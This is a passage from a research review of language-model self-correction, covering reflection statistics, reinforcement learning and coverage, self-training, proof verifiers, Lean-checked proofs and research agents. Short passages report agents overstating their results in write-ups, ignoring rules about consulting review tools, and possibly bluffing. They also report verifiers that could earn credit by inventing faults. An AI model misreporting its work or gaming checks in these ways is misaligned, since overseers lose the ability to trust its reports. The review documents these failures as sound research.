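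More than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection had therefore corrected about a fifth of the wrong first answers, net of any right ones it spoiled. This estimate is rough because a small model decided where to stop and sometimes made mistakes. On the difficult AIME 2025 competition problems, stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points.

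Their definition also excludes corrections a model makes before it first states an answer. If a model notices a wrong equation on line three, fixes it and answers correctly on line ten, the study counts this as a correct first try. Reasoning models can recover from errors planted partway through a solution, so self-correction may account for some of the accuracy of these first answers.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on solutions that stated an answer several times. They cut the solutions off after the first, second, and up to the sixth statement of an answer, and kept the total number of training tokens equal. Training on the longest solutions gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3. Reinforcement learning similarly improved the first answers of two MiroMind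 models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and added at most 0.3 points to the gain from reflection.

They also varied the share of training solutions in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Llama's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one was 5.0% when no solutions contained corrections and 5.3% when all of them did. Qwen's chance fell from 4.1% to 3.6%. Training these models to imitate corrections therefore helped them no more than it had helped Gemini 1.5 Flash.

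Measurements inside a model support the same conclusion. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. Probes trained to detect planted reasoning mistakes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no clear improvement. But accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so these results may not show what longer training does.

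### Whether training extends the model's reach

Yue and colleagues examined where improvements in first answers come from by comparing trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

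An invented example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A on 10% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. Afterwards, it solves A on 90% and B on 0.1%. Its average success with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but its expected coverage with 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because it now rarely solves B.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and measured the change on two tests.

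| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve, which fits the theory of sharpening. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the pretrained model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did better than its starting model however many attempts both were given. This is presumably because the teacher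 supplied reasoning that the smaller model lacked.

The table also shows that most of the gain in accuracy came before most of the loss in coverage. On the competition problems, single-attempt accuracy rose 14.9 points in the first 150 steps, while coverage fell 0.8 points. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose another 3.2 points and coverage fell another 4.4. For a deployed agent, which usually has no answer key to pick out the one success in 256 attempts, the rise in single-attempt accuracy from 10% to 28% matters more than the lost coverage.

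#### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning if it has enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing with 1,024 attempts per problem would find the right answer to about 64% of the problems.

Wen and colleagues therefore counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the solutions. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

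Yue and colleagues had already checked whether guessing could explain their results. They read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern also held when they removed easily guessed problems from AIME 2024 and when they switched to programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

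Reasoning is difficult to judge, however. Yue and colleagues present the solution about the 900 residents as correct, but in it the model adds the four ownership totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. It reaches the correct answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel out. The judge that Wen and colleagues used may have had the opposite bias, favoring the fuller explanations that trained models write, because it was itself a reasoning model. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the crossover on AIME, but they can't easily explain it in programming.

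Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more probable, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. This is compatible with the conclusion of Yue and colleagues, because the proof requires that the model's samples already include some correct reasoning.

#### Training length and choice of problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that standard training loses coverage because most of it goes to problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already almost 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise coverage, but it makes the model's solutions more alike.

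One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on two sets of hard problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved in 256 attempts. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem on average once in a thousand attempts has a 23% chance of at least one success in any 256, even without training.

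Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its coverage on hard tests rose above that of the original model. Plain GRPO gives every attempt a weight of zero when all of them fail, so they used a reward that made the wrong solutions less probable. The training contained no right answers, but it made the model more likely to try other solutions.

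Their full method, which concentrates on problems with few or no successes, mostly preserved coverage. On three of four tests, coverage with 256 attempts ended between 0 and 0.4 points above the original model's. On AIME 2025 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30.

Training for longer on varied tasks might further extend the range of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues describe two 2025 projects that offer some evidence for this. ProRL, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss of coverage. Its researchers suggested that earlier experiments had used only one subject and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. AceReason-Nemotron reported significant gains in coverage with up to 1,024 attempts, including on recent programming problems. The programming results conflict with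 those of Yue and colleagues, so the outcome seems to depend on how the model is trained as well as on the subject.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how sharpening, or making a model more reliable at steps it can already perform, could be enough to let it solve problems that were practically out of reach. The chance of completing a solution shrinks with every step. If a model gets each of 40 independent steps right 80% of the time, it completes the solution about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost always produce no success. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the solution 13% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

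*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features associated with reasoning were undetectable early in reinforcement learning but clearly active by the end, a further sign that training changes the model. But the features may have been present early on and too weak to detect, and even if they were new, that wouldn't show that the model can solve new problems.

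These results suggest that the starting model's coverage is a soft limit. Standard training mostly stays within that coverage and can shrink it, while better-targeted or longer training sometimes extends it. The experiments by Yue, Wen and Chen all scored single responses and used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the systems that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026. Yue and colleagues suggest that training agents to act over many turns could give them experiences that a pretrained model would never generate.

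### Training the judge

Answer keys can't grade some kinds of work, such as mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model, called a verifier, to grade proofs by listing their faults. Because the verifier can earn credit by inventing faults, a second check, called meta-verification, tests whether they are real. The model that writes the proofs earns rewards for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As its proofs become harder to check, the system uses more computation to verify them and trains a better verifier on the results.

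The paper reports high scores in competition mathematics. The same training may also improve first drafts, so the scores alone wouldn't show how much self-correction contributed. The verifier is also a language model, so it may miss the same errors as the prover.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trains a single model to both solve problems and critique answers. The model first learns to write critiques of solutions, after which the prompt determines which task it does. Reinforcement learning is then used to try to make its reflection more accurate.

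A critique also seems to teach something that a correct solution doesn't. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a model writes a solution, and a teacher with extra information indicates which next words it would have preferred. Given a reference solution, the teacher showed no special preference for words such as "wait" or "but" after an error, but given a critique of the error, it preferred such words two to three times as often as at comparison points. Training on critiques written with access to the answer improved on GRPO, and training on the model's own critiques achieved most of that gain.

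In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), an expert model reviewed an agent's trajectories, explained its mistakes and supplied better actions. Agents trained on the explanations did better in every setting than agents trained only on the corrected actions. Most of these critiques came from a stronger model, so the gain is partly distillation. However, the results for Gemma 4 31B suggest that a model can also learn from critiques it writes of its own work if it has privileged information while writing them.

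### When a model supplies its own training signal

All of these methods use an answer key or a stronger model at some point, except perhaps where a model's own critiques are good enough. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, removed both to see how far a model could train itself. They used puzzles in which the solver has to work out from characters' statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

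In the simplest version, a Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions and judged each one repeatedly. Training favored solutions the model usually accepted over those it usually rejected. In another version, the model criticized and revised its solutions, and training favored a revision the model accepted over the earlier attempt it had rejected. A third version used the answer key to label the solutions. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight.

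| Model | Before training | Own verdicts, best setting | Own critique and revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Qi and colleagues found that the smallest model gained nothing from revising its own work and often turned right solutions into wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model achieved 72% of the gain obtained with the answer key, and the 12-billion-parameter model achieved 87%. Qi and colleagues say that the largest model reached 98.5% of the accuracy obtained with the key, but that figure overstates the improvement from training, since the model was already at 89% beforehand.

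Qi and colleagues interpret this as a capability threshold and suggest that a model needs an accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its verdicts contain more signal than noise. Three models from one family are weak evidence for a specific number, and Qi and colleagues note that other studies have improved models as small as 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest model did improve when its solutions were labeled using the answer key, so it could learn from a reliable signal but could not recognize which of its own answers were correct.

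The 4-billion-parameter model showed the same weakness on harder puzzles. Its own judgments improved its accuracy, but much less than an answer key did. After the model had trained itself on puzzles with two or three people, Qi and colleagues continued the training on puzzles with four or five. When the model kept judging its own answers, its accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people reached 20.6%, twice the original 10.3%. When the researchers checked its answers against the key instead, its accuracy reached 29.8%.

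Self-training also left the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts largely unchanged, so the models mainly became more reliable on puzzles they could already solve. The gains were smaller still when the training questions included proofs and other open-ended work. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on MATH and 2.2 on the knights-and-knaves puzzles, while Qwen2.5 7B gained 2.5 points on MATH but lost half a point on the puzzles. Qi and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't reliably tell plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, though they couldn't rule out the different mix of training questions as the cause.

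## Self-correction observed in today's strongest systems

The training experiments used models far weaker than those that now prove theorems and write research papers. Observations of the strongest systems partly fill this gap because they cover recent models on hard, realistic tasks. But observers seldom control for other factors. When a system solves a problem after many rounds of checking, the cause may be the checking, a more capable model, search tools, an expert's guidance or the number of attempts. Developers also have more reason to describe their successes than their failures.

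### Who checks the mathematics

The checking step in self-correction is easiest to see in mathematics. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system in which models write, check and revise solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that does the same for research problems.

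In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had improved a bound concerning the Riemann zeta function, which describes the distribution of prime numbers. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where that function equals zero.

Some of these systems have a language model read the proof and judge whether it is right. Others use Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

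| System | Checks by the model | Checks by a proof checker | Checks by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad pipeline, 2025 | Lists faults in each draft; must pass the final one five times | None | MathArena, an independent evaluator, graded a second contest |
| Aletheia, 2025–26 | Approves or rejects each draft | None | Mathematicians graded the answers it returned |
| Zeta function bound, August 2026 | Subagents refereed the proofs, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again | Lean | Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper; two outside experts examined it |
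| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Not recorded in the proof | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers | Experts vetted the formal statement; dozens of people compiled the code |

### A model that grades its own proofs

In the Olympiad pipeline, one model performs every step without web search, code or other tools. It writes a proof and tries to improve it. Under a new prompt, it then acts as a strict grader and lists faults without fixing them. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and deletes mistaken complaints. It then revises the proof, but if it disagrees with a complaint, it can clarify the disputed passage instead of changing the argument. The review and the option to clarify should both lower the harm rate. The program accepts a proof only if it passes five separate gradings.

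The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, or 83%, with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The paper gives 85.7%, apparently by mistake. MathArena had tested the same models by having each write 32 solutions per problem and pick its best. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. On a 2025 contest for university students, MathArena scored the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 94.5% and Gemini alone at 57.7%.

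These gains are much larger than those in most experiments on intrinsic self-correction, but correcting errors may account for only part of them. Gemini almost always used its full allowance of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, and Huang and Yang consider that allowance too small for a typical Olympiad problem. The improvement step gave the model a second allowance, so it may often have been finishing a proof rather than fixing one. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure repeatedly, and the comparison with MathArena's scores doesn't control for the amount of computation.

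They also did not measure how reliable the grader was, though in their experience it seldom missed a serious error. If it missed an error at random one time in five, the error would survive five gradings only about once in 3,000 tries. But an error that looks right to the model every time would pass all five, which is the situation Brilliant's bound describes. All three models failed on Problem 6, a problem about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's attempt wrongly assumed that each tile lies entirely to one side of the uncovered squares.

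### Aletheia and the cost of wrong approvals

Feng and colleagues noticed that a model can recognize flaws it overlooked while writing if it reviews the finished answer in a separate step, without the thinking behind it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of thought may misleadingly support a wrong answer. GPT-5 was also better at judging its own patches in a fresh context.

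Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini. They take turns until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. On 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools. Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system using the same base model, scored lower at every amount of computation tested, including amounts larger than Aletheia used. Extra computation therefore can't explain the difference, although Aletheia's prompts may have contributed.

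Aletheia can also decline to answer. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, but more than 82% of those were right. Declining makes it more useful to a mathematician with limited time for checking, even on problems where it can't correct its errors.

Open problems were a much harder test. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as unsolved. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians could definitively judge 200 of them right or wrong.

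| Verdict on the 200 answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Nine of the 13 fully correct answers had earlier solutions in the literature.

More than two thirds of the approved answers were wrong, but the verifier may still have been fairly good. If it rejected no right answers on the 488 problems without a returned answer, it would have approved all 63 technically correct answers and blocked about 78% of the wrong ones. Most approvals would still be wrong because so few of the answers it checked were right.

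The 50 answers to unintended readings of the questions show a different weakness. Feng and colleagues observe that the model tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whatever way makes it easiest to answer. The verifier, a copy of the same model, evidently accepted these interpretations too, so its check didn't help.

Aletheia did better in February 2026 with newer base models. It attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems with unpublished solutions. Two runs with different base models returned answers to the same six problems. When Feng and colleagues took the better answer to each problem, most of the experts they consulted judged each one correct. But choosing the better answers required those experts' judgments. Counted separately, 9 of the 12 answers were correct, one by a vote of five to two. The other three included a proof with a critical flaw and an answer to a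 misread question.

Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem. The comparison favors Aletheia because they chose problems on which it had succeeded.

Tools helped with some kinds of error more than others. After it was trained to use web search, the model rarely invented papers, but it still cited real papers for results they don't contain. Running Python code reduced its calculation errors only slightly, perhaps because it made few to begin with.

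Newer systems spread the work over many agents. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two such systems, Danus and Ansatz, which store intermediate claims for later use and accept them after a language model reviews them. A wrong approval could therefore undermine every later proof that uses the claim. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, guided by an expert, failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, an established result in algebraic geometry. Pharos, a multi-agent system built on the same model, found one on its own in 20 hours. Better checking may explain the difference, but many agents working for 20 hours can also make far more attempts.

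### What Lean adds

Claude's work on the zeta function began with 650 ideas, none of which worked. A staff member who isn't a mathematician told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which refereed one another's work and ran thousands of numerical checks. The result raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's account omits the number of errors the subagents caught, so we can't tell from it how much their refereeing contributed.

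Some of Claude's doubt in this episode was unhelpful. It was skeptical that it could make progress, and Anthropic thinks that messages such as "keep going" helped it overcome this. If Claude had stopped because of its doubts, it might never have found the result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a similar forecast, in which Claude gave an effort to prove the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days. One forecast can't establish poor calibration, but models can evidently underestimate their abilities as well as overestimate them.

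The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release. Experts had already confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

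Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors. Rubinstein ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but this doesn't weaken the result because Lean's kernel and a second, independent kernel did the actual checking.

Such a checker avoids the problem that Aletheia's verifier had, because it almost never approves a false proof. A system can therefore fail thousands of times and still identify its one valid proof. The remaining limit is whether the system ever produces one.

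But the finished proof and its certification don't show how well Claude corrects itself, because they don't record how many wrong turns it took or whether Claude, Alpöge or Lean caught them. Alpöge also contributed a great deal. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes working out an idea in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding setting for the full problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of the work as months of repeated, expert-guided attempts.

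Lean also certifies only the formal proof, which may differ from an accompanying argument in English. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

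Bastounis and colleagues also found discrepancies in a major result. One estimate in OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is stronger than the corresponding estimate in its Lean proof. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. But a passing Lean proof can't show that a model has found and fixed the mistakes in its written reasoning.

### Finding errors in someone else's paper

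Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so automated checking depends on a model's judgment. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, University of Zurich, 2026) tested how well models find errors planted in papers that evaluate public policies. In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

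The 99% figure is for papers with a single planted error. The models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained several, as a weak draft often does. Their confidence scores were also too poorly calibrated to show when a person could safely skip the review.

Recall, the share of errors found, doesn't measure false alarms. A verifier that objected to every sentence would have a recall of 100%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an expert's help to test precision, the share of reported errors that are real, but they tested an older model, Codex 5.5, so their result doesn't show how many false alarms accompany the 99% recall of Codex 5.6 Sol. Evaluating an agent that revised a paper after every alarm would require both figures from the same model, since each false alarm could lead the agent to spoil a sound passage.

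Finding a planted error also differs from finding one's own. The verifier didn't make the planted mistake, whereas a model reviewing its own paper may still hold the assumption that caused the error. Earlier models corrected errors in a user's message far more often than the same errors in their own text. The study shows that recent models have much of the knowledge needed to recognize such errors, but it doesn't show that they would recognize them in their own work.

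Models can find real errors in other people's work too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours.

### Research agents that don't change course

Agents that had to do original research were much less able to correct themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently developed and the models had never seen. SDPO teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best effort achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

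These agents had external feedback, because they could run experiments and measure the results. They failed to turn that feedback into a better idea, which suggests a limit on what the models could produce, at least within the budget. Their write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. The agents may have misjudged their results, or judged them correctly and described them too favorably, and it is impossible to tell which from the write-ups alone.

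*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents responded to negative feedback by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same unpromising direction. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also ignored explicit rules about how often to consult AI tools for reviewing their work. Adding a caveat may make a paper more accurate, but it leaves the underlying error in place, so counting each response to criticism as a correction would overstate how much these agents had fixed.

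### Older results without a rerun

Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that studies of intrinsic self-correction have become rare. Nearly all new systems base their critiques on an external signal, such as running code or retrieving documents. Several negative results therefore still rest on superseded models, and nobody appears to have repeated them on the leading models of late 2026:

- GPT-4's loss of accuracy when it revised its answers without new information, in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.
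- The failure of non-reasoning models to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's message, which Tsui measured.
- The high confidence that Theron's four small models reported at faulty steps.
- The damage that two small models did when they repaired code without seeing tests or a description of its purpose.
- The overconfidence of the early-2026 coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

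In a newer test by Bui, rechecking raised Gemini 4.0 Argon's accuracy by only one point. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models have solved intrinsic self-correction, but it comes from one model and one procedure.

Mathematical systems that use Lean could provide better evidence. If their developers kept every formal draft, Lean's kernel could check each one before and after revision. The results would give the recovery rate and the harm rate for models that can prove new theorems.
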